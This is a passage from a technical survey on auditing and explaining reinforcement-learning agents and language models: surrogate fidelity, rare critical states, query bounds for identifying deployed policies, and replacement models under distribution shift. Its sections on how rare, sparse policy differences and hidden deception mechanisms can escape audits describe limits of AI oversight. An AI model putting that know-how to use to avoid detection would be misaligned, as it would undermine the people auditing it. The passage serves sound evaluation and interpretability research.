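Amitai and Amir run one agent and check which action the other would choose at each step. When the two disagree, the second agent takes over for a few steps before the simulation returns to the point of disagreement. To rank the disagreements, they put both agents' state values on a common scale, add them together for each of the two resulting states, and compare the totals. A larger difference ranks higher. They then swap the agents' roles and repeat. In their experiments, people identified the better agent more successfully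 with summaries of these disagreements than with separate summaries of each agent.

An evaluator could compare a system and its surrogate in the same way. A decision tree usually has no values of its own, so the ranking would need the system's values, a separately trained estimate or simulation results. Simulation is the safest choice when a good simulator exists, because it does not depend on what the system has learned. But it can only test situations that occur during the simulated episodes. Amitai and Amir ran ten simulations per comparison, and ten warehouse episodes would have only a 1% chance of including a person in the path.

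### How errors in value estimates hide critical states

Neural networks often learn values by reducing an average squared error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a common version weights each squared error by how often the policy visits the state, so errors in rare states add little to the average. If the warehouse vehicle's network overestimates the value of driving on by 20 when a person is ahead, this adds 20² × 0.000005, or 0.002, to the average. An error of 0.1 in every state adds 0.01. Correcting the small error therefore lowers the average five times as much as correcting the large one.

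Missing data make this worse. A system that always brakes for people has no data on what happens when it doesn't, so its estimate for driving on is a guess based on other situations. As the system's behavior improves, its records contain less evidence about the consequences of bad actions. Training usually includes some random actions, but few will coincide with a rare event.

Grushin and colleagues found a likely case of this kind of error in a strong Pong agent. The agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, but the measure of criticality they took from its network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. They note that earlier evaluations of such measures mostly penalised false alarms and ignored missed critical states, because the researchers had no true criticality values for comparison.

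Simulation can correct for this by assigning a safety margin to each level of the quick measure. The margin is the number of random actions the agent can take with about 95% confidence that its expected loss will stay within a chosen limit. In Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of situations with the smallest margins. A supervisor who watched only those situations would see far more losses than one who watched the same number at random, but would still miss more than half.

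Value-based measures also missed a critical moment in a test by Ciftci and colleagues, in which a robot had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. Just before the grasp, a small misalignment could make the hammer fall, but two measures based on action values, including the one from Huang and colleagues, peaked later, during contact. Both combine the values of all possible actions, so they depend on accurate estimates even for actions the robot would never take.

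The policy's uncertainty is an unreliable substitute for values. Huang and colleagues also suggest treating a state as critical when the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, meaning it strongly prefers a few actions. *CARL* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in agentic reinforcement learning, with higher entropy in more critical states. The difference probably comes from training. Huang and colleagues rewarded their agents for acting randomly where the choice made little difference, so a strong preference indicated importance. Without that reward, high entropy may mean only that several options look plausible. A vehicle whose policy is confidently wrong about people would have low entropy with or without the reward.

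### Fidelity gaps between subgroups

Surrogates of models that make single predictions have a similar problem when they fit some groups of people worse than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. One of their measures is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group the surrogate fits worst, and the other is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups.

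The largest gaps were for neural networks that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. With LIME, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below overall fidelity. For surrogates of the whole network, the gap was 13.5 points with an additive model and 11.5 with a decision tree. On the defendant data, no gap from the overall figure exceeded one point, so the problem varies greatly between tasks.

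The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity to a neural network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the overall figure. With two groups, the lower group's distance below the overall figure equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the sample. The sex with lower fidelity must therefore have made up about two thirds of the sample. Comparing a group with the overall figure understates the gap between groups when that group is large.

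Such gaps can mislead an auditor who uses a surrogate to check for discrimination. Suppose a system approves 60% of applicants in each of two groups. A surrogate copies it perfectly for the first group but rejects a sixth of the applicants the system approved in the second, so it approves only 50% of that group. The auditor will see a ten-point difference in approval rates that the system does not have. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors in the two groups. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel, so a surrogate can get the approval rates right and still be wrong about many individuals.

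Changing how the surrogate was trained helped only sometimes. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's linear models got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in the data for decision trees did not consistently reduce the gaps, and on the intensive-care data it substantially increased the gap for one type of model.

In the warehouse example, fidelity for steps with a person in the path is 99.9995 points below the overall figure, so reporting it separately would reveal the fault. But Balagopalan and colleagues knew their groups in advance because the data recorded each person's sex or race. Records of a vehicle's episodes may have no label for "person in the path", and a measure of criticality can supply that label only if its values are correct. An evaluator can start with a list of known hazards, create each one deliberately in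 a simulator or controlled test, and report fidelity for each separately.

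## How many queries it takes to find a rare difference

Suppose an auditor wants to find out which of many near-optimal policies a company has deployed, but can only query the policy by presenting a state and observing its response. Shihab and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates when each candidate can be distinguished from the others in only a few states. A few queries may be enough if the candidates differ in common states.

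### Occupancy Rashomon capacity

The number of candidates depends on which policies count as different. Shihab and colleagues compare occupancies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all states and actions. It is 0 for identical occupancies and 1 for policies that never take the same action in the same state. Policies count as distinguishable when this distance exceeds 1 − γ, or 0.01 if γ = 0.99. The occupancy Rashomon capacity is then

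C(ε) = log₂ N(ε)

where N(ε) is the smallest number of occupancies such that every policy within ε of the optimum lies within 1 − γ of at least one of them. If N(ε) is 1,024, the capacity is 10 bits. The auditor succeeds by naming an occupancy within 1 − γ of the deployed policy's, with a probability of at least two thirds.

Very rare differences do not count under this definition. Two warehouse vehicles might differ in only one step out of 200,000, when one brakes for a person and the other does not. They are then about 0.000005 apart, so at γ = 0.99 an auditor could confuse them and still succeed. The capacity theorem therefore concerns uncommon differences, but not ones this rare.

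Like the Rashomon set itself, capacity depends on the class of policies the auditor considers.

### The hidden-branch example

Shihab and colleagues construct an example in which a start state leads at random to one of M branches, each a long chain of states. Every step earns a reward of 1, and the action never affects what happens next. Policy 1 takes an unusual action throughout branch 1 and the usual action everywhere else, policy 2 does the same for branch 2, and so on. All M policies are optimal. A query on branch 7 returns the unusual action only if the company has deployed policy 7. Otherwise, the query rules out only policy 7.

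A set of candidates has b-sparse signatures if, in every state, at most b of them deviate from a common background response. In the hidden-branch example, b is 1.

The bound follows from counting candidates. Suppose all M are equally likely, and each query returns the policy's exact action probabilities in one state.

1. Each query can produce an unusual response for at most b candidates, so n queries can do so for at most nb.
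2. The deployed policy is among those candidates with a probability of at most nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it.
3. Otherwise the auditor has seen only background responses. At least M − nb candidates remain, and a guess among them is right with a probability of at most 1/(M − nb).

Adding the two ways to succeed gives

nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) × (1/(M − nb)) = (nb + 1)/M

With 16 candidates and b = 1, a 90% success rate takes 14 queries, because 13 queries succeed at most 87.5% of the time and 14 succeed 93.8% of the time. With 1,024 candidates, the same success rate takes 921 queries. Choosing the states at random does not improve the worst case.

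Shihab and colleagues call this exponentially hard because each extra bit of capacity doubles the number of queries. The number is not exponential in the size of the environment. Their construction with 1,024 branches has about 16.8 million states, so 921 queries cover very few of them, and exact queries in every state would identify any policy completely. The search becomes unmanageable when the branches correspond to combinations of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 combinations, and with one candidate for each, a 90% success rate takes about 944,000 queries. A language model's input texts are combinations of this kind, with far more than 20 features.

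The core of the argument is much older. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considered a learner who must find one unknown string among N by asking about one string at a time. An adversary who always answers no, eliminating only the string asked about, forces the learner to ask N − 1 questions. Shihab and colleagues apply the same kind of counting to policies with equal returns.

### Many good policies that are easy to tell apart

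High capacity alone does not make auditing hard. Shihab and colleagues show this with a 6×6 grid in which an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one. Every shortest path has five moves right and five moves down, so there are 252 optimal paths. The auditor can identify the policy's path in 10 queries by querying the starting square, following the action returned, and repeating this at each new square. If the 252 candidates had 1-sparse signatures instead, a 90% success rate would take 226 queries.

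The difference comes from how many candidates each answer eliminates. Half of the paths start by going right and half by going down, so the first query eliminates 126 candidates. On an 8×8 grid, 14 queries are enough for 3,432 paths.

These 10 queries identify the policy's occupancy, but they do not show what it would do on squares away from its path. Differences there could matter if the environment changed, as with the taxi policies that failed when they had more jobs.

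### When the auditor sees only sampled actions

Many policies choose actions at random, and an outsider usually sees one sampled action per query. Shihab and colleagues study a test with M possible states. The policy either samples its actions from a distribution p₀ in every state, or uses a different distribution, p₁, in one state the auditor does not know.

Let β be the KL divergence of p₁ from p₀, which measures how much evidence one sample from the right state provides on average. If the auditor spreads n samples over the M states, about n/M of them come from the right one, so the total evidence is about nβ/M. The test needs a fixed amount of evidence, and n therefore has to grow as M/β. If the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed difference may add up to at most one third, the steps of the proof give

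n ≥ (8/9) × M/β

One row of the results has 64 states and two actions. The policy normally takes each action half the time, but in the unusual state it takes one of them 52% of the time. This makes β about 0.0008, so the auditor needs at least 71,000 samples. With exact responses, 57 queries would identify one of 64 candidates with 90% success.

Shihab and colleagues get the 160,000 in this row by dividing 64 by the square of 0.02, which is half of β. They present the figure as a scale, not an exact minimum. They also give a cautious budget of about 3.3 million for testing every state separately while avoiding false alarms. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 8,800 samples per state, or roughly 570,000 in total, would be enough for the one-third error limit.

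When each sample is very informative, M/β can greatly underestimate the number of samples needed. In the researchers' example from the video game Breakout, the agent's preferred action changes in one of 10,000 screens, and β is 3.61. The formula gives 2,773 samples, but an auditor who took that many would leave most screens unchecked. Meeting the same error limit requires sampling at least two thirds of the screens, or 6,667.

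### Whether real policies resemble the hard case

The hard cases are artificial. Shihab and colleagues built the hidden branches to have sparse signatures, and in their examples with trained agents they imposed the differences themselves. They say these examples apply the formula to measured quantities and do not prove that all such environments are hard. Their results do not show that ordinary training produces large families of policies that differ only in separate, rare states.

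Real language models often differ in common situations too. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) recorded how often 94 models gave each answer to everyday requests such as "Name a sound". After that, 40 one-word answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. With 1-sparse signatures, 40 queries could identify the right model at most 44% of the time. Many of these models came from different developers, though, so they were probably easier to tell apart than versions of one model trained with different seeds.

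Small changes to a model can also show up in its response to an unrelated prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and averaged the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, although changes made with LoRA adapters were harder to find. Only 23% of the services they could reach through a large gateway returned these probabilities.

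Both results are evidence against the idea that typical language models have sparse signatures. But detecting a difference does not show whether the model behaves differently in a rare situation that matters. Identifying the model helps answer that only if someone has already recorded what each candidate does in that situation.

Common behaviour can sometimes reveal rare behaviour directly. Amin, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension*, describe a set of functions that each have one special input hidden among a very large number. The outputs for a few other inputs give its position in binary, so 10 queries are enough to find it among 1,024 possible positions. Without those inputs, the learner would have to search the positions one at a time. Finding such clues in trained policies would require evidence that certain common responses go with certain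 rare ones.

The bound also assumes that all candidates are equally likely. If an auditor knew that half the probability fell on 10 of 1,024 branches, querying those 10 first would find the deployed policy half the time. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' preferences from the agents' training histories, which suggests that such knowledge is sometimes available.

Assuming that the auditor can query any state directly also makes the search easier. In the hidden-branch example, an outsider who could only watch episodes would see a random branch each time. With 1,024 branches, it would take about 2,360 episodes to have a 90% chance of seeing the unusual one, compared with 921 direct queries.

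### What shortens the search

**A list of candidates.** Shihab and colleagues prove that an auditor with a suitable list of representative policies can identify the deployed one by querying a set of states that includes, for every pair on the list, a state where the two differ. They conclude that the hard part is finding the list. But the auditor in the hidden-branch example knows all the candidates and still needs about one query per branch. A list helps when it is short or when its members differ in common states, as Parikh's models did.

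An auditor who can read a network's activations can sometimes estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, did this for tokens that small transformers would produce with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so a one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates similar ones.

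The estimates depend on an assumed distribution of activations and can be biased if that distribution is wrong. The auditor also has to choose the token in advance. Because the method searches activations instead of texts, it does not identify a request that would produce the token.

Gross and colleagues had a formal model that listed every state the taxi could reach, so they could compare their taxi policies without guessing where they might differ. They still had to query each policy in all of its reachable states, but each query was only a calculation on a network they had.

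A formal model can also support more powerful queries. In Angluin's problem, the learner may be able to ask whether a proposed set contains the whole unknown set and receive a counterexample if it does not. One such query reveals the unknown string. Similarly, a model checker can return a counterexample for a policy, such as a reachable state where the policy breaks a rule. The checker then does the searching, which is practical only if the model is accurate and small enough.

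**Training toward a reference.** Developers can also reduce the number of near-optimal policies before an audit begins. Shihab and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for distance from a trusted, optimal reference policy:

score(π) = V(π) − λ × TV(d^π, d⁰)

V is the scaled value, TV is the total variation distance, d⁰ is the reference policy's occupancy and λ sets the size of the penalty. The reference policy has the highest possible value and no penalty, so any policy whose score is within α of the reference's is at most α/λ away from it. If λ is at least α/(1 − γ), all such policies count as the same and the capacity is zero.

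The test used the 252 paths of the 6×6 grid, with α = 0.01 and a reference path that goes right five times and then down five times.

| Penalty λ | Largest distance from the reference | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

At a penalty of 0.05, the only other path left cuts the corner and differs from the reference in two of its ten moves. Raising the penalty to 0.10 leaves only the reference.

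The proof requires a reference that is already optimal, and developers rarely have one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a similar penalty in gridworlds with a flawed reward. The reference was a safe policy that could still improve. In many cases, no penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the reference and a policy that exploited the flaw.

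Occupancy is also difficult to measure in large environments. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a practical method that trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the difference in occupancy. A simpler penalty on differences in action probabilities did not improve on the original policy's true reward in two of the environments tested.

Even with an ideal reference, the penalty does little to remove very rare differences. A policy that differs from the reference in one step out of 200,000 loses only 0.0000005 at λ = 0.10. Training could therefore leave that difference in place, and the capacity would still be zero.

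### Checking a surrogate state by state

An evaluator who compares a surrogate with the deployed system faces a similar search. The evaluator can easily calculate the surrogate's action in any state, but must query the system to learn its action. Suppose the states fall into 1,024 groups, one query is enough to show whether the system and the surrogate disagree in a group, and they disagree in at most one group. If a disagreement exists and is equally likely to be in any group, checking n groups finds it with probability n/1,024.

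Many successful checks may therefore provide little reassurance. If the evaluator starts with a 50% chance of a disagreement, finding none in 512 groups lowers that chance only to 33%. After 921 groups, it is still about 9%. Making the surrogate easier to read does not reduce the number of checks, because the evaluator is missing information about the system.

Establishing high average fidelity takes far fewer queries. If 299 states drawn at random from the relevant distribution show no disagreement, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%, however many states there are. Angluin found the same contrast in learning. Identifying an unknown binary string of length k exactly can take 2ᵏ − 1 queries, while the number of random examples needed for an approximately correct answer grows in proportion to k. An approximate answer can still be wrong about strings that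 rarely occur.

The calculation for 1,024 groups assumes that a check in one group gives no information about the others. Neural networks often respond similarly to similar states, so fewer checks may be enough in practice, but the evaluator needs evidence of that similarity before relying on it. The groups may also be less uniform than they look, like the cells in Liu's CartPole rules, and then one query per group would be too few.

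Narrowing the question shortens the search most reliably. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the system and surrogate agree in 20 specified states can find out with 20 exact queries, without identifying the rest of the policy. The two may still disagree in other states.

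## Surrogates under distribution shift

A surrogate that rarely disagrees with its system when an evaluator measures fidelity can disagree with it often later. In the fog example, the surrogate "always drive fast" matches policy A on 99% of steps inland. On the coast, where a fifth of the steps are foggy, it matches on only 80%, although neither the surrogate nor policy A has changed.

Li proves a general version. Let P be the original distribution and A a region that seldom occurs. The shifted distribution is (1 − λ)P + λP(· | A), where λ is the extra weight on A. If the surrogate disagrees with the system at a rate ε overall and ε_A inside the region, the new disagreement rate is

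(1 − λ)ε + λε_A

For fog, ε is 0.01 and ε_A is 1, so a λ of about 0.19 raises disagreement to 20%. Li concludes that no simplified explanation can stay faithful under every distribution. That is hard to dispute, because any surrogate that differs from its system on some inputs will fail if those inputs become the majority. An evaluator still needs to know which shifts are likely and how far fidelity would fall under them.

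### Three kinds of shift

The environment may change, as when the company moves the vehicle to the coast, or when a taxi has to complete more jobs, as in the test where policies with identical behaviour diverged. Average fidelity from the old environment then no longer applies, whether the evaluator measured it on the system's states or the surrogate's. For example, the fidelity of Eshbaugh's surrogate for house prices dropped from about 0.65 to 0.289 in the lowest income group. Comparisons in individual states remain valid, because the two policies still choose the same actions there as before and only the frequency of each state has changed.

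When a surrogate acts, it can reach new states even if the environment hasn't changed. The coast surrogate in the earlier example had 90% fidelity on the system's states and 0% on its own. Fidelity on the system's states therefore cannot predict how closely a surrogate will follow the system once it is running. It remains valid for someone who reads the surrogate while the system chooses the actions.

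**The developer updates the system but not the surrogate.** Every fidelity figure then describes an old version, including comparisons in individual states. If the evaluator knows how often the two versions disagree, the new fidelity has limits:

disagreement with new system ≤ disagreement with old system + disagreement between versions

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the old system on 2% of states, and an update changes the system's action in 5% of states, about the same share as one late training update changed in the Atari agents. The surrogate then disagrees with the new system on 3% to 7% of the same states. The new system may also visit different states, where these bounds don't apply.

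### Simplified transformers on bracket languages

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simplified copies of a network still match it on unfamiliar inputs. The networks were two-layer transformers that completed strings of brackets. In a valid string, each closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so after "([]" the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The language had 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training strings nested them at most ten deep.

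The researchers scored the networks on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. Accuracy was perfect on arrangements seen in training but with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

The networks' first attention layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the matching bracket. In an attention layer, each position has a query and a key, which were lists of 32 numbers in these networks. The layer compares a position's query with the keys up to that point and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best.

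Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most.
- **Clustering** sorted queries and keys into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest group.
- **One-hot attention** gave all the attention to the single best match.

They calculated the directions and groups from 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needed no data. They then compared each simplified network's predictions with the original's.

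With four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version matched nearly 100% of the original network's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the network was still almost always right, but the SVD version often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. An engineer who relied on either simplification would expect failures that the network does not have.

One-hot attention had the opposite fault of slightly outperforming the original network on deeper strings, so an engineer relying on it would overestimate how well the network copes with depth. Its close match to the network on new arrangements did not guarantee fidelity under this other shift.

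Part of the gap for SVD and clustering appeared without any distribution shift. The strings with familiar arrangements were unusually short, with at most 30 brackets. Almost all fresh strings drawn from the training distribution had new arrangements, and the results on them were nearly identical to those for long strings with new arrangements. Measuring fidelity on ordinary new samples would therefore have revealed this part of the gap. Only the test with deeper nesting needed strings that the training distribution could not have produced.

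### Why the simplified models diverged

The simplified queries and keys captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This helps because there is always an even number of brackets between a bracket and its partner. In a short string, knowing this may leave only one plausible match, but a long or deep string can contain several, and the network then needs the exact depth. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

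One reason a simplification might lose this information, Friedman and colleagues suggest, is that the training strings may not use some directions that matter only at greater depths, so SVD discards them. Fitting the simplification to deeper strings as well could prevent that.

A feature can also be important but vary little, and more data may not fix this. Suppose one direction records whether depth is odd or even with the values −10 and 10, while another separates two even depths with the values −1 and 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so keeping only the first direction preserves 99% of the variation but loses the distinction the network needs.

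One-hot attention failed for a different reason. On deep strings, the original network often gave the correct bracket the most attention but still gave too much to others. The simplified network did not reproduce this fault because one-hot attention puts all the attention on the best match.

### Code completion and later bracket experiments

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They applied SVD to one attention head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not clearly differ on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because other clues in human-written code often indicate which bracket comes next.

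The gaps were largest when the model had to look something up precisely, for example to close a bracket or repeat a variable name. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

The comparison included only characters the original model got right, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified model. The test could not detect a simplification that corrected the original's mistakes, as one-hot attention did. The models were also small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

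In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied what a network's workings on familiar inputs reveal about its behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Each training string was either valid or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking their order.

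All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind, and the surrogate "count the brackets" would have had at least 99% fidelity to each. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, some networks followed the counting rule and others the order rule. A few judged these strings by their first bracket, a rule they could not have used on familiar strings because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

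Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a network would follow. Networks with heads that tracked violations of bracket order usually rejected the unfamiliar strings correctly. However, disabling these heads showed that some had been working against the order rule. Disabling a head had only weakly correlated effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

An internal pattern can therefore help predict behaviour without causing it. The researchers confirmed the link by checking hundreds of networks on unfamiliar strings, but an auditor with a single deployed model would need other evidence that a pattern predicts its behaviour.

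### Replacement models for language models

Researchers now build simplified copies of much larger language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced one such copy, called a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers but replaces its blocks of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the blocks' outputs as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can try to label each feature and trace how it influences others on a given prompt.

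The fidelity of a replacement model depends heavily on the text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a full replacement picked the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process it studied. The models and transcoders also differed, so the choice of prompts may explain only part of the difference.

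A replacement layer's errors can also give later layers unfamiliar inputs, much as a surrogate's actions can lead it to new states. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes two ways to test replaced layers. In a clean-input test, each replacement receives the original model's activations. In an error-propagating test, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. Small errors can add up. If each of 18 replacements preserved the top token 96% of the time and their errors were independent, all 18 together would preserve it only 48% of the time.

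*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically what happens when the text changes. A model's activations are largest along certain directions, and a dictionary trained on those activations learns to cover those directions. A change of language, for example, can rotate the directions the model uses. Suppose the activations for English lie along one line and those for another language lie along a line 30 degrees away. A dictionary that covers only the English line misses 25% of the new activations' squared length.

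The remedy rotates the dictionary toward the new directions, then refits it to activations from the new text. It needs no labels and doesn't change the rule that determines which features are active. In tests on several language models, it matched or outperformed every retraining method in the comparison, including full retraining on the new text.

This suggests that fitting an explanation to the new data can close part of the gap. But the evaluator needs a sample from the new distribution, and there may not be one before deployment. The method also adds no features, so it cannot reveal a mechanism that none of the existing features respond to. Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning or effect may change even when it is active on the same inputs.

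### When a mechanism is missing from the replacement

Suppose an auditor searches a replacement model for a mechanism that produces deception and finds none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the difficulty of interpreting such results the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same output through different computations, so the original may contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks. The replacement may also contain features or circuits that do not exist in the original.

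The mechanism may be missing from the replacement because the original doesn't have it, because the replacement failed to copy it, or because none of the tested prompts activated it. An engineer reading the warehouse surrogate faces the same uncertainty, since the surrogate has no rule for braking even though the system brakes for people.

A negative result still counts as evidence if the search would probably have found the mechanism. Suppose the auditor initially estimates a 20% chance that the mechanism exists. Finding nothing lowers that estimate to 11% if the search detects half of such mechanisms, and to about 1% if it detects 95%. The auditor could estimate the detection rate by searching replacements for models in which researchers have planted a similar mechanism, although a naturally learned one might be harder to find.

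High agreement on outputs does not establish the detection rate. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found one kind of circuit missing from the smallest model, and takes the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor replacement as the reason. That agreement does make a gross failure unlikely on those prompts, but the replacement could still have produced the same tokens through a different computation.

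Positive results are easier to check, because researchers can intervene on the corresponding activations in the original. The survey recommends interchange interventions for this and suggests training replacements to pass them. It also proposes work on a theoretical limit to how much the replacement's computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction error.

### Rules that transfer to other grid sizes

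A surrogate's form can determine whether it keeps working after a shift. Garrido-Merchán tested this on DoorKey, a grid game similar to his other key-and-door task but available in several sizes. He trained 15 networks on an 8×8 grid and, as surrogates for each, extracted one ordered list of Prolog rules and four decision trees. He then ran all of them on 6×6 and 16×16 grids without further training.

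The rule list and two of the trees used relational features, such as whether the agent faces the key. The other two trees used absolute coordinates, with splits such as "agent's column is at least 5". The table gives interquartile mean returns. CART and VIPER are both methods for fitting trees.

| | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
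| Relational tree (CART) | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Relational tree (VIPER) | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Coordinate tree (CART) | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| Coordinate tree (VIPER) | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

Rules and trees both transferred when they used relational features, so the features explain the transfer better than the choice between rules and trees. A feature like "facing the key" means the same thing on a larger grid, unlike "column 5". The coordinate trees were also much larger, with medians of 359 and 387 leaves, compared with 17 and 14 for the relational trees. The Prolog list had nine rules.

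These figures measure return, so they do not show that the successful surrogates act like the network on the new grids. On 8×8 grids, the Prolog rules agreed with the network on 90.7% of held-out states and the relational trees on about 98.7%, yet both transferred equally well. The coordinate trees must act differently from the network on the new grids, because they earned zero return at sizes where the network succeeds.

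Garrido-Merchán concludes that fidelity on the training grid is the wrong measure for this task. That is right if the goal is a readable agent to replace the network, but the rules' transfer to new grid sizes could mislead someone who wants to understand the network. The navigation features he supplied contain a shortest-path search, so the rules can navigate a grid of any size. The network also handles the new sizes, but it may do so differently and fail on a layout where the search would succeed.

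### Training a surrogate for the worst case

Developers can also prepare a surrogate for shifts before they happen. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) begins with a case in which fidelity on the original data does not predict fidelity after a shift. Suppose two inputs always have the same sign in the data. The system outputs yes when the second is positive, and the surrogate outputs yes when the first is positive. Fidelity is 100%, but it drops to 50% if the inputs become independent and each is positive half the time.

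Their method chooses the surrogate with the smallest error under the worst shift in a chosen family:

minimise over g: max over δ in Δ of E[ ℓ(g(x), f(x)) ], with x drawn from p_δ

Here f is the system, g is the surrogate, and ℓ measures their disagreement. The distribution p_δ is the original distribution with every input shifted by δ, and Δ is the set of allowed shifts. Lakkaraju and colleagues limit both the change in any one feature and the total change across features.

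The worst shift for the whole distribution is difficult to calculate, so the method applies the worst shift for each input separately and averages the resulting errors. This average can overstate the true worst-case error but never understate it. If one shift causes errors on half the inputs and another causes errors on the other half, the true worst-case error is 50%, but the average is 100%. For surrogates such as logistic regressions, training repeatedly finds a harmful shift for an input and adjusts the surrogate to reduce the error there. For rule sets, training samples possible shifts instead.

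Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted surrogates to neural networks using data from one US state, school district or county, then measured their fidelity on data from another. The robust surrogates were either one model for everyone or several models for different subgroups. LIME and SHAP also combined several local models, while MUSE, an earlier method, produces rule sets.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
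|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| Robust, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Robust, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| Robust, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| Robust, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

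The robust surrogates lost between 0% and about 7% of their original fidelity, compared with 12–23% for the earlier methods. But a small drop does not guarantee high fidelity after the shift. On the bail data, the single logistic regression lost little and still ended with lower fidelity than LIME and SHAP. The robust surrogates with several rule sets support the method most strongly, because they had the highest fidelity before and after the shift on all three data sets. They still disagreed with the networks on 22–29% of cases after the shift.

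These were real differences between places, and the researchers did not use them to choose the family of shifts. But any guarantee covers only shifts within that family. Suppose the delivery vehicle slows in fog and at junctions, the two never coincide, and a readable surrogate can include only one of these rules. Inland, 1% of steps are foggy and 3% are at junctions.

| Surrogate's fidelity | Inland | Coast, 20% fog | Town, 10% junctions |
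|---|---|---|---|
| Slows only at junctions | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| Slows only in fog | 97% | 97% | 90% |

Ordinary fitting to the inland data selects the junction rule. A worst-case method whose family contains inland and coastal driving selects the fog rule, whose lowest fidelity is 97%. If the family contains only inland and town driving, the method selects the junction rule, whose fidelity falls to 80% on the coast. Making the family as broad as possible does not solve this, because if it includes a place that is always foggy and another made up entirely of junctions, both surrogates have a worst-case fidelity of zero.

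*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures how much the average explanation changes under ordinary shifts instead of the worst case. A score of 1 means no change. The score measures stability rather than fidelity, so a method that gave the same explanation for every input would score 1. A faithful explanation should change if the system relies on different features after the shift.

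### Keeping an explanation valid after an update

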